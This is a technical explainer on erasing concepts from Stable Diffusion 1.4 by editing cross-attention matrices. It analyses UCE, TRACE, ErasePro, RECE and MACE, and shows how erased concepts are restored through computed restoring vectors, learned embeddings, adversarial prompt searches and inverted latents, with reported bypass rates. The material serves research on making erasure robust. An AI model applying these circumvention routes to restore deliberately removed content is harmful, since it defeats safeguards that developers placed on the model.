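# How an erased concept can still reach the image after a cross-attention edit

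## How do words reach the picture, and what does the edit change?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, such as a living artist's style or a particular kind of object. Developers train these models on huge, mostly uncurated collections of internet images, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) notes, and some of what the models learn is later unwanted. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) points out that retraining on cleaned data is prohibitively expensive and that anyone with the model's weights can bypass a filter on its output. Researchers therefore change the weights directly.

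One common way to erase a concept is to change only the matrices through which the prompt enters the picture, so that the words for one concept produce the signal for another. For example, "golf ball" can be made to produce the signal for "sphere". The edit takes seconds to a minute, and afterward the model often draws something else when a user asks for a golf ball. Whether the edit also closes every other path by which a golf ball could reach the picture depends on how the model makes pictures.

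Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022, is old by now, but it is still the standard test animal. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, call it the most widely used base model in earlier erasure research. (Several newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers and run words and image through joint attention.)

### From a prompt to 77 vectors

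A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "a photo of a golf ball" becomes six tokens, one per word. The tokenizer then adds a start marker before them, an end-of-text token (EOT) after them, and 69 padding tokens to bring the sequence to 77 positions. Most of what the image model receives about this prompt therefore sits at positions where the user typed nothing.

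The 77 tokens go into the text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, adds a second vector that marks the position, and passes the sequence through twelve layers. Each layer contains self-attention, in which every position takes in a weighted mixture of information from positions in the same sequence. CLIP restricts this with a *causal mask*: a position may draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that decides how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$, the mask sets

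$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{whenever } j > i,$$

and the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, gives a score of minus infinity the weight zero.

Because of the mask, the vector at each token can contain information only from that token and the ones before it. The vector at "ball" can therefore include information about "golf", which it needs to distinguish this ball from a football, but the vector at "golf" contains nothing about "ball". The vectors at the EOT and the padding after it can include information from the entire prompt. The start marker has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt.

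The encoder outputs a contextual embedding for each position, a vector that includes information from other tokens. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "An image of Church", where the vector at "Church" also carries weak traces of the words around it. The vector for "golf ball" therefore depends on the sentence in which the words appear.

### What the denoiser does with them

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a type that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the model generates images in this compressed form. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. Generation starts with random noise in those cells. The denoiser estimates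 the noise in the latent, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the latent into pixels.

The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Convolutions combine each cell with its neighbours, and self-attention lets distant cells exchange information, so that the left and right edges of a ball can match. Neither takes in text directly. The text enters through cross-attention, while the current noise level is added inside the convolutional blocks. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) treats these as two distinct kinds of conditioning. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places the cross-attention layers at three levels of resolution, so the text enters repeatedly, at several scales.

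In a cross-attention layer, let $h_p$ be the features of the image at position $p$, and $x_i$ the text vector at position $i$. The layer multiplies them by three learned matrices:

$$q_p = W_Q h_p, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The layer compares each query with all 77 keys, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

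$$a_{pi} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{77} \exp(q_p \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_p = \sum_{i=1}^{77} a_{pi}\, v_i ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Rombach and colleagues write the same thing in matrix form as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$. In plain terms, the keys settle *where* in the picture a word has influence, and the values settle *what* it contributes there. The query depends on the half-finished image and changes from step to step. Keys and values depend on the text alone, so for a given prompt they come out the same at all 50 steps. That is why someone can edit them without generating a single picture.

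The layer then adds its result to $h_p$ rather than replacing $h_p$. Every block in the network has this kind of residual path, so whatever the image features already contained carries through unless a later block cancels it. The text can therefore only modify image features that are already there.

One more mechanism makes the push much stronger. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

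$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise and $s$ is the guidance scale. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps and a scale of 8 to generate sample images from several Stable Diffusion versions. That scale multiplies the difference the text makes to the noise estimate by eight, including any trace of a golf ball that survives an edit.

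### The objective of Unified Concept Editing

The edit that serves as the reference case is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. It replaces each key matrix and each value matrix with a new one. Write $W^{\text{old}}$ for any one of the original matrices and $W$ for its replacement. The method chooses the $W$ that minimises

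$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2, \qquad v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_* .$$

$E$ is the set of targets, the concepts to erase, and each $c_i$ is the text vector for one of them. The vector $c_*$ belongs to the anchor, the concept that takes the target's place. $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve. So the first sum penalises the new matrix if it sends "golf ball" anywhere other than where the old matrix sent "sphere", and the second penalises it for sending, say, "tennis racket" anywhere new. (In the paper's notation $v_i^*$ covers both cases. For a key matrix it is a target key, for a value matrix a target value.)

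This is ordinary least squares, and the solution is easiest to read in matrix form. Let $C$ be the matrix whose columns are the target vectors, $V$ the matrix whose columns are the outputs wanted for them (the $v_i^*$, in the same order), and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the preserved vectors. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives an equation that is linear in $W$, and solving it yields

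$$W = \big(V C^T + W^{\text{old}} D D^T\big)\big(C C^T + D D^T\big)^{-1}.$$

The edit is called closed-form because it uses one formula and no training. The formula inverts the matrix in the second bracket, which is 768 by 768. Each concept raises the matrix's rank by at most one, so with fewer than 768 concepts it has no inverse. Adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix fixes this, and is equivalent to adding a third penalty on any change to $W$. Novello and Tonello include this term when they write out the UCE objective.

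Their version of the solution also makes something visible that the original layout hides. Since $v_i^*$ is itself $W^{\text{old}} c_*$, the old matrix factors out on the left, and what remains depends only on text vectors. The edit is therefore equivalent to one fixed transformation of the text vectors, the same for every layer, with the old matrices still in place behind it. For a single target $c$ and no preserved concepts it shrinks to a line:

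$$W x = W^{\text{old}}\Big(x + \frac{c^T x}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}\,(c_* - c)\Big).$$

For any text vector $x$, the edited layer gives the output the old layer would have given if $x$ had first been shifted in the direction from the target to the anchor. The size of the shift depends on $c^T x$, the overlap between $x$ and the target vector $c$. If $\lambda$ is small, the target itself moves almost all the way to the anchor (99% of the way when $\lambda$ is a hundredth of $\lVert c\rVert^2$). A vector at right angles to $c$ does not move. Zhang and colleagues make the same observation in matrix terms, noting that with one target the update has rank one.

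The edit also affects unrelated concepts, because it slightly moves any vector that overlaps with those being edited. The preserved set $P$ is meant to limit this movement for important concepts, but it can't prevent it entirely, since least squares minimises the total error and doesn't guarantee that any single term is small. Kumar and colleagues describe a trade-off for closed-form edits in general, in which weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones damage the images.

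### Which vector stands for "golf ball"?

The formula takes one vector $c$, but the encoder produces a vector for each token position. Gandikota and colleagues match the last token of the target phrase with the last token of the anchor phrase. For "golf ball", they use the vector at "ball".

The edit worked well enough in the paper's own test, which used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to label 500 generated images for each of ten object classes. The classifier recognised 97.4% of the golf-ball images as golf balls before the edit and 0.8% afterwards. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 76.1% to 79.0%, although the edit had no explicit list of concepts to preserve. Averaged over the ten classes, accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, though the classifier still recognised 14.8% of the garbage-truck images.

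Zhang and colleagues ran UCE on the same class in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with "sphere" as the anchor, and got a very different result, with 99.0% before the edit and 56.0% after. They attribute this to the last-token rule. The edit changes "ball" to "sphere" but leaves "golf" unchanged, and a model given something like "golf sphere" tends to keep drawing golf balls. This explanation fits the causal mask, since the vector at "golf" never contained "ball". They also report that editing all the tokens of the phrase lowers the figure to 2.0%, but that comparison needs some caution because the starting value they quote, 12.0%, is the one their results table gives for cassette players.

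The gap between 0.8% and 56.0% is too wide to attribute to a single cause. The two groups also grade the pictures differently (Zhang and colleagues merge near-duplicate labels), and the choice of anchor probably matters a lot when half of the phrase is unchanged. At the least, the claim "UCE erases golf balls" is specific to one choice of vectors and one set of prompts.

### How little of the model changes

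Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, each with one key matrix and one value matrix, so there are 32 matrices to replace. Each matrix takes a text vector of 768 numbers as input. The length of its output depends on the width of the network at that layer.

| Width of the layer | Layers | Weights in one matrix | Keys and values together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 245,760 | 2,457,600 |
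| 640 | 5 | 491,520 | 4,915,200 |
| 1,280 | 6 | 983,040 | 11,796,480 |
| Total | 16 | | 19,169,280 |

The total agrees with the 19 million that Novello and Tonello give for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture. Podell and colleagues count 860 million weights in the whole denoiser, so the edit changes about 2.2% of them. The share is higher in the larger SDXL, at roughly 340 million out of 2.6 billion, or 13%.

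The edit leaves everything else unchanged. The text encoder produces the same vectors for "golf" and "ball" as before. In the cross-attention layers, the query matrices keep their old values, and so do the output matrices that feed the result back into the image features. The edit also doesn't change the autoencoder or the denoiser's convolutions, self-attention layers and feed-forward layers. These three kinds of layers hold most of the denoiser's weights and draw the curved surfaces and small dimples. An edit this small could be enough if the golf ball had no other way to reach the image, but the weight count gives no reason to assume that.

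### Suppression, removal and the open routes

*Suppression* means the target no longer appears in images generated from the tested prompts, while *removal* means the model no longer contains what is needed to draw it.

The classifier scores above are evidence of suppression. To learn anything about removal, researchers use probes, tests that look for the target in an edited model by means other than its plain name. Whether a successful probe proves that the concept never left is itself in dispute, partly because some probes bring a good deal of information about the target along with them. A route, in what follows, is any path by which information about the target reaches the image. On the architecture alone, these deserve a look:

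1. **Other input vectors.** The formula moves a text vector according to its overlap with the target vector, and the old matrices still sit behind the shift. Some other vector may therefore produce the old keys and values. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* makes a related complaint about closed-form edits: they represent the target by the encoder's response to a few short prompts that name it, and paraphrases get past them.
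2. **Other words in the prompt.** "Golf" is the simplest case, and words that merely tend to accompany the target are another.
3. **The end-of-text and padding positions.** All 70 of them come after "ball", so the causal mask lets each one draw on the full phrase, and cross-attention includes every one of them in its sum.
4. **The denoiser's own weights.** The layers that turn a vague shape into a convincing golf ball may need only a slight push from the text, or a start from a latent that already contains one.
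5. **Image prompts and reference images.** Some add-ons feed pictures to the denoiser through key and value matrices of their own, which an edit to the text matrices leaves alone.
6. **Joint attention.** Where text and image tokens pass through the same layers and both change along the way, there is no separate cross-attention layer of the kind that UCE edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

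## Which inputs does the edited layer still let through?

The UCE objective has terms only for the vectors to erase and the vectors to preserve. According to *SPEED* (2025), a paper on a later closed-form edit, UCE represents each concept with a single vector. The edited layer is still one matrix multiplication, which determines what happens to any other vector the text encoder might produce.

The edited key matrix multiplies every vector in the prompt by the same numbers, regardless of the vector's position or the word it came from. How much the edit affects a vector depends only on its overlap with the target vector, so the edit can shift a padding vector while barely changing the vector at "ball" in some unusual sentence.

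### A worked example in three dimensions

Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every vector comes out as it went in. Let the target be $c = (1,0,0)$, the anchor $c_* = (0,1,0)$ and the regularisation $\lambda = 0.1$. The single-target form of the UCE solution then gives

$$W = I + \frac{(c_* - c)\,c^T}{1.1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

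The first direction is roughly what the vector for "golf ball" has that the vector for "sphere" lacks, and the second is the reverse. The third is everything else, which may include a dimpled surface or a tee.

| Input | Overlap with the target | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the target | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0.91, 0) |
| (0.2, 0, 0.98) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.18, 0.98) |
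| (11, −10, 0) | 11 | (11, −10, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The target lands close to the anchor but not on it. About 9% of the old signal remains because of the penalty $\lambda$.

The second input has the same length as the target and points mostly in the third direction. The edit removes nearly all of the small part that overlaps with the target and leaves the 0.98 component in the third direction intact. If the model learned to associate that direction with golf balls, this information reaches the image features as it would without the edit. The formula can't prevent this because its only input about golf balls is the vector $c$.

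The third input looks absurd, but its output is exactly what the target produced before the edit. No residue or approximation is involved.

### Why an exact way back exists

The edited matrix in the example is invertible, so every output comes from exactly one input. Some input therefore still produces the target's old output, and anyone who knows the matrix can compute that input.

The same holds for a single-target edit of any size. Call the transformation that UCE applies to the text vectors $M$, so that each edited matrix is $W^{\text{old}}M$. Then $M$ is invertible unless $\lambda + c^T c_*$ happens to be exactly zero, and the input that restores the target's old output is

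$$x = c + \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lambda + c^T c_*}\,(c - c_*).$$

The restoring vector starts at the target and moves away from the anchor, the opposite of what the edit does. How far it moves depends on how much the target and anchor overlap. In the example they are at right angles, and the restoring vector is almost 15 times as long as the target. With the anchor $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ instead, the restoring vector is $(1.57, -1.14, 0)$, only about twice as long as the target. This slightly complicates the usual advice on choosing anchors, because a related anchor such as "sphere" does less damage to the picture but also makes the restoring vector easier to reach.

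In a real denoiser, one vector has to produce the right keys and values in all 32 matrices at once. For plain UCE, this is no harder than doing it for one matrix, because the factor $M$ is the same in every layer and a vector that undoes it for one matrix undoes it for all of them. It is harder for methods that change each layer in its own way, for instance by training, because no common factor exists and a single vector has to be a compromise. The narrowest layers allow some freedom, since their matrices turn 768 numbers into 320 and many inputs share an output, but the widest layers don't.

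Multiplying all 77 text vectors by the inverse of $M$, for both the prompt and the empty prompt, makes the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce exactly the image the unedited model would have produced from the same noise. This matters little in practice, because anyone who can compute $M$ already has the original weights or could download them. But it shows that an invertible edit changes which inputs lead to a golf ball without removing anything the old matrices could express.

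CLIP's text encoder will not produce a vector 15 times as long as usual, whatever the user types, because it ends with a layer normalisation, which brings every vector to the same length before a learned rescaling. It might still produce a vector that partly recovers the old signal, and the denoiser may not need an exact copy.

### A theorem about perfect erasure

Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, offers a theorem that seems to contradict all this. Let $e_w$ be the text vector of the word to erase and $e_u$ that of a neutral word. The theorem's condition is that in every cross-attention layer, in every head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side) and at every denoising step, the edited matrices give both vectors the same key and the same value, so that the difference between the two vectors comes out as zero:

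$$W_K (e_w - e_u) = 0, \qquad W_V (e_w - e_u) = 0 .$$

For any prompt containing the word, the edited model therefore produces the same distribution of images as the original model does when the neutral word replaces it. Carter calls this perfect erasure. The proof is that identical keys and values give identical attention results at every layer and step, so the two runs never diverge.

The proof draws a conclusion about the whole model from a condition on only two vectors, and that condition isn't enough to support it. Setting every key and value matrix to zero satisfies the condition, since zero equals zero, but prompts then no longer affect the output, whereas the neutral prompt does affect the original model's output. To rule this out, the proof would also need to assume that the edited matrices treat every other text vector exactly as before. A linear map generally can't meet that requirement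 and still change its output for the target, because if it keeps its old outputs for 768 linearly independent vectors, it keeps them for every vector, including the target's.

The condition also treats $e_w$ as one fixed vector, although CLIP's vector for a word depends on the sentence. Replacing "ball" in the prompt also changes the vectors at every later position, but editing the matrices leaves those vectors unchanged, so they still carry information about "ball". The theorem applies only to prompts that contain the word, so it doesn't cover a synonym, a learned vector or a latent that already contains a golf ball.

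Taken literally, the condition has one advantage over UCE, because a matrix that sends the difference between two distinct vectors to zero is not invertible. Carter gives a rank-one projection that does this. In the three-dimensional example, it would send both the target and the anchor to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and no input could then produce the old output $(1,0,0)$, but it would change "sphere" as much as "golf ball". The third direction would still pass through unchanged.

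But TRACE doesn't apply this projection. The update in its method section maps the target to the anchor's *old* output, which is the single-target UCE edit with $\lambda = 0$. Whenever the target and anchor vectors overlap, this update also changes the anchor's output. The target and anchor outputs therefore differ, so the theorem's condition fails and the matrix stays invertible. Carter then scales the update down by a factor between zero and one, which moves it further from meeting the condition.

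According to the paper, the model may still fail on complex prompts or certain stylistic cues after this step. The complete method adds a round of fine-tuning, but its reported scores are still imperfect. Carter reports a harmonic mean of 85.6% across ten object classes for three scores: how rarely a classifier finds the erased class, how well it finds the others, and how rarely synonyms bring the erased class back. The text gives the first score as near 100% and the second as 76%, so the third would have to be about 84%, which means synonyms would still work roughly one time in six.

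### Does an exact match close the gap?

In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ErasePro, a method that aims to remove errors like the 9% left over in the example. They define the alignment residual as $\lVert WX - W^{\text{old}}Y\rVert^2$, where the columns of the matrix $X$ are the targets and the columns of $Y$ are the anchors. They show that this residual is almost never zero when the objective also penalises changes to $W$. They argue that the error grows when the prompt is more complex than the ones used for the edit, and that parts of the target then return.

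Their remedy is to turn the wish into a constraint. Among all matrices that send every target exactly to its anchor's old output, ErasePro picks the one closest to the original:

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + (W^{\text{old}}Y - W^{\text{old}}X)(X^TX)^{-1}X^T .$$

The inverse exists only if the target vectors are linearly independent. In the example, the target now goes exactly to $(0,1,0)$, but this exact match applies only to the listed vectors. The second input goes to $(0, 0.2, 0.98)$, so the third direction passes exactly as it did before. If the anchor is instead $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the input $(1.67, -1.33, 0)$ still fully restores the target's old output.

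The residual may also be a smaller problem in real models than in the example. CLIP's final normalisation gives a vector of 768 numbers a squared length of 768 before the learned rescaling. For a single target of that size, the penalty weight of one that Chen and colleagues assume would leave a residual of 1/769, or about 0.1%. With several nearly parallel targets, the error is larger in the directions where they differ, so this estimate doesn't rule out the concern. But it suggests that complex prompts cause trouble mostly because, as the paper also mentions, they produce different text vectors from the ones in the edit.

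The results are compatible with that reading. Chen and colleagues erased six objects and characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 200 images for each, using ten prompts that named the target. CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised the target in 98.8% of the original model's images, in 14.8% after UCE and in none after ErasePro. All of UCE's failures came from one pair, "man" replaced by "dog", where CLIP still recognised the target in 88.5% of images. UCE had already reached zero for the other five targets, and for four art styles in a separate test. If a general residual were to blame, the failures would probably be spread more evenly.

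ErasePro changes more than the constraint. It starts at the first layer of the text encoder, where it edits the query, key and value matrices of the self-attention, then moves on to the cross-attention layers. Chen and colleagues do this to protect image quality, because they found that a change of the same relative size does far more harm in the denoiser than in the encoder. Editing the encoder moves the vectors for "man" toward "dog" before they reach the denoiser. This earlier shift could easily account for the improvement, and the comparison with UCE doesn't separate its effect from that of the exact constraint.

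### What happens when someone searches for the vector

To test whether usable restoring vectors exist outside the algebra, researchers search for them with an optimiser. Textual Inversion, a technique from image personalisation, adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and adjusts the 768 numbers of its input vector until the model, prompted with that word, reconstructs a given picture as well as possible. The model's weights don't change. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, were the first to report that such vectors restore erased concepts. The vectors raised a classifier's average accuracy on ten objects erased with UCE from 2.9% to 59.4%.

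These vectors enter *before* the text encoder, which mixes them with the rest of the prompt and normalises the result, so nothing as extreme as $(11,-10,0)$ can reach the cross-attention layers. If they still bring the concept back, then the encoder can produce inputs that lead to it.

The broadest test is that of Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures (airplanes, frogs, ships and so on), from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then tried three kinds of input:

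- **Text prompts** that name the target, with five templates and 30 random seeds for each class, as well as versions that a search procedure had altered to bring the concept back.
- **Learned embeddings** from Textual Inversion, one for each reference picture.
- **Inverted latents.** Here the sampler runs backward from a finished picture to the noise that would have produced it, and the edited model then starts from that noise.

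For the last two, Weng and colleagues distinguish a white-box setting, in which the search or inversion uses the edited model, from a black-box setting, in which it uses the unedited model and the result is then applied to the edited one. They measure the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of generated images in which the object detector GroundingDINO finds the target.

The paper compares UCE with two other methods. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from the target. One version of ESD trains the cross-attention layers and another trains the remaining layers, and the paper doesn't specify which one it used. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains small add-on modules against prompts that an adversary keeps improving.

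| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the target | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt altered by a search | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
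| Inverted latent with the target named, white-box | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Inverted latent with the target named, black-box | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

UCE with learned embeddings reaches 90.4%, which is close to a full recovery compared with the unedited model's 96.1% on the plain prompts. These images start from fresh random noise, so the object doesn't come from the initial latent.

Training an embedding on a picture of an airplane explains only part of how the airplane gets through. The embeddings in the black-box row come from the same pictures and the same 1,500 optimisation steps, yet they reach only 35.7%. The remaining 55 percentage points come from fitting the embedding to the *edited* matrices, as we would expect from the argument about directions. Training on the unedited model does nothing to steer an embedding away from the target vector, so the embedding probably overlaps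 with it and is blocked by the edit. Training on the edited model favours any direction that the edit left open.

The rates behind the average vary a good deal between objects. Black-box embeddings brought back the airplane in 7.3% of UCE's images, compared with 36.0% for the plain prompt, but they brought back the automobile in 92.0%. Weng and colleagues suspect that automobiles are harder to suppress because they vary so much in appearance. They also found that adding a little random noise to the reference pictures raised UCE's black-box average from 35.7% to 54.2%, presumably because the noise pushed the embeddings away from the familiar directions.

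The highest figures, around 95%, need the most careful interpretation because they require a picture that already shows the object. Running the sampler backward and then forward again with an empty prompt is a way of copying that picture, and a model could do it well without being able to draw an airplane from scratch. The text contributes almost nothing, since classifier-free guidance has no difference to amplify when the prompt is empty. UCE changes the response to "airplane" but barely changes the response to an empty prompt, which would explain why its white-box and black-box results are nearly the same (94.9% and 95.2%). ESD and Receler evidently alter the denoiser's behaviour even without a prompt, since their rates drop when the inverted noise comes from the unedited model.

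The headline claim of reproduction above 90% in the white-box setting combines two findings of very different weight. With learned embeddings, it holds for ESD and UCE but not for Receler, and it requires access to the edited weights and a separate optimisation for each picture. This is evidence that the cross-attention layers still let the concept through. With inverted latents, the claim holds for all three methods, but only with an empty prompt and a starting point that contains the object. This mostly shows that editing the cross-attention layers doesn't interfere with a picture supplied through the latent. Weng and colleagues accordingly apply their countermeasure to the latent. Partway through sampling, it replaces the region where the target appears with fresh noise, which lowers UCE's reproduction rate from 94.9% to 54.4%.

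### Finding the vectors first

If an optimiser can find restoring vectors, so can the person making the edit. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build their method, RECE, on this idea. It begins with an ordinary UCE edit. Then it looks for the vector $c'$ that comes closest to producing the target's old keys and values in the edited model:

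$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert c' \rVert^2 ,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. This too is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so RECE needs no images and no training. It adds $c'$ to the list of vectors to erase, edits the matrices again, and repeats. The whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1.2 for UCE alone.

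With $\mu = 0$, the solution is the restoring vector from the invertibility argument, which is exact in every layer. Gong and colleagues fed this vector to a UCE model and got the erased concept back, which confirms the algebra in a real network. But erasing this vector badly damaged unrelated images. They therefore use a positive $\mu$, which favours short vectors, because a short $c'$ changes the matrices less when the next edit erases it.

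In the three-dimensional example, a larger $\mu$ keeps the derived vector smaller but leaves less of the target in its output. With $\mu = 0.001$ the vector is about $(9.0, -8.2, 0)$, and its output, $(0.82, 0.01, 0)$, is still mostly golf ball. With $\mu = 0.1$ the vector shrinks to $(0.50, -0.41, 0)$, and its output contains hardly any of the target. The scale of $\mu$ doesn't carry over to a real model, where the sum runs over many matrices. Gong and colleagues make this tradeoff class by class, using 0.1 for golf balls, which UCE already erases well, and 0.001 for churches and garbage trucks, which it doesn't.

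On the ten object classes from the original UCE test, one round of RECE lowers the classifier's average accuracy on the erased class from 2.6% to 0.3%. Golf balls go from 0.8% to zero and churches from 8.4% to 2.0%. Five of the ten classes were already at zero under UCE, and RECE does not change them. The largest gain is for garbage trucks, which go from 14.8% to zero, but erasing them also sharply lowers accuracy on the other nine classes, from 78.7% to 65.4%.

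Those figures come from prompts that name the object. In harder tests in the same paper, Gong and colleagues ran automatic searches for prompts that bring back erased unsafe content. A search without access to the model's weights succeeded in 33.1% of cases against UCE and 13.4% against RECE. Two searches that used the weights succeeded in about 80% of cases against UCE and about 65% against RECE. Finding vectors in advance, as RECE does, helps most against an attacker without access to the weights.

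The 65% is instructive because the erasure was complete by RECE's own standard. In an experiment with five rounds, the derived vectors stopped producing the concept after the third, and Gong and colleagues stop there because further rounds would only hurt image quality. But failing to find a vector that produces the concept is weak evidence that no input can, because the loop looks for one short vector that imitates the old output of one other vector. A prompt supplies 77 vectors, and together they can push the denoiser toward a concept even if none of them reproduces the old keys and values.

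More rounds wouldn't change this in principle, because each new edit generally leaves the matrices invertible. If someone erases the example's vector $(11,-10,0)$ in full, with the same anchor and the same $\lambda$, the target's old output can still be produced, but the input that produces it is now about $(-235, 236, 0)$, more than 20 times as long as the one before. RECE does make progress in the sense that it moves the exact restoring vector further from anything a text encoder would produce. However, the searches that succeeded against RECE used ordinary tokens and didn't need the exact vector.

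## Do other words in the prompt still carry the concept?

UCE's last-token rule leaves part of a two-word name untouched. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason Stable Diffusion 1.4 still generated golf balls after the edit. They found the same weakness in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a classifier still recognised 61% of the golf-ball images after the edit. For cassette players the figure was 41%, but it had been only 60% before the edit. They argue that the problem is smaller for artists' names because the last token of a name like "Van Gogh" carries most of its meaning.

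The last-token rule can't be the whole explanation. French horns, chain saws and garbage trucks also have two-word names, and the same code edits only the second word. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier recognised none of them after the edit. The first word probably makes the difference. A caption that mentions golf often belongs to a picture with a golf ball in it, whereas "French" is only weakly associated with horns.

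Editing every token of the phrase cut recognition of the target to 2.0% and also did less harm to the other nine classes, whose accuracy fell by 16.2 points instead of 20.8. (Here too, the 20.8 matches the results for cassette players, not golf balls.) Zhang and colleagues are also promoting a rival method, Double Projections, which keeps a list of preserved vectors exactly unchanged during the edit. It lost only 3.3 points in the same comparison. None of the other nine classes is related to golf or cassettes, so the test doesn't measure whether editing "golf" also ruins images of golf courses.

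Two different things can go wrong with the other words in a prompt:

- **A leak:** the text encoder copies information about the target from its own token into another word's vector.
- **A gap in coverage:** a word or phrase evokes the concept by itself, and the edit never dealt with it.

"Golf" is a gap in the edit's coverage rather than a leak, because its vector contains nothing from "ball". Replacing the target word would remove a leak, because the encoder would have nothing to copy into the other words' vectors.

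### What the later words can pick up

The first "a" has the same vector in "a golf ball on a wooden table" and "a sphere on a wooden table", because the causal mask keeps it from taking in information from later words. The later words "on", "a", "wooden" and "table" can each take in some information about the golf ball at any of the encoder's twelve layers. An edit to the vector at "ball" affects the information about the golf ball in the vector at "table" only as far as the two vectors overlap.

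T5, a text encoder that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use alongside CLIP, has no causal mask. Each position draws on the whole prompt, so even the first "a" can carry information about the golf ball. Putting the target at the end of the prompt keeps information about it out of the other words in CLIP, but not in T5.

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the traces a concept leaves in other tokens' vectors are enough to bring it back. The paper describes every token's vector as enriched by the entire prompt, which is true of T5 but not of CLIP. In its main demonstration, the vector at "puppy" is replaced with the final end-of-text vector, and the model still draws a puppy. This is good evidence that the end-of-text vector carries the concept, but much weaker evidence that the vector for a word like "table" does, since "table" has a meaning of its own and its vector may carry only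 a little information about the puppy.

### How MACE edits the neighbours

MACE treats the traces and the target word as separate problems. For the traces, Lu and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as one with "airplane" and one with "sky" in its place. They then look for a key matrix that gives each neighbouring word in the first prompt the key it would have had in the second:

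$$\min_W \; \sum_i \lVert W e_i - W^{\text{old}} e_i' \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W p_j - W^{\text{old}} p_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of a neighbouring word when the prompt contains the target, $e_i'$ is the vector of the same word when the prompt contains the generic term instead, and the $p_j$ are vectors to preserve. The same objective applies to the value matrices. As in UCE, this is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution.

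CLIP's causal mask simplifies the first sum. A word before the target can't attend to it, so $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are identical, and the corresponding term penalizes any change the new matrix makes to that word's output. Only the terms for later words favor a change.

Lu and colleagues say that the target's keys remain unchanged at this stage, to protect other concepts that share words with it. But the same matrix multiplies every token, and the second sum determines whether the target's keys change. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, one for "table" and one for golf balls. Let "table" be $(1, 0.2)$ after "golf ball" and $(1, 0)$ after "sphere", let the target be $(0, 1)$, and let the old matrix be the identity.

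If the preserved set contains the ordinary "table", $(1,0)$, the only matrix that satisfies both sums exactly is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It removes the trace from "table" by deleting the golf-ball coordinate altogether, so the target loses everything too.

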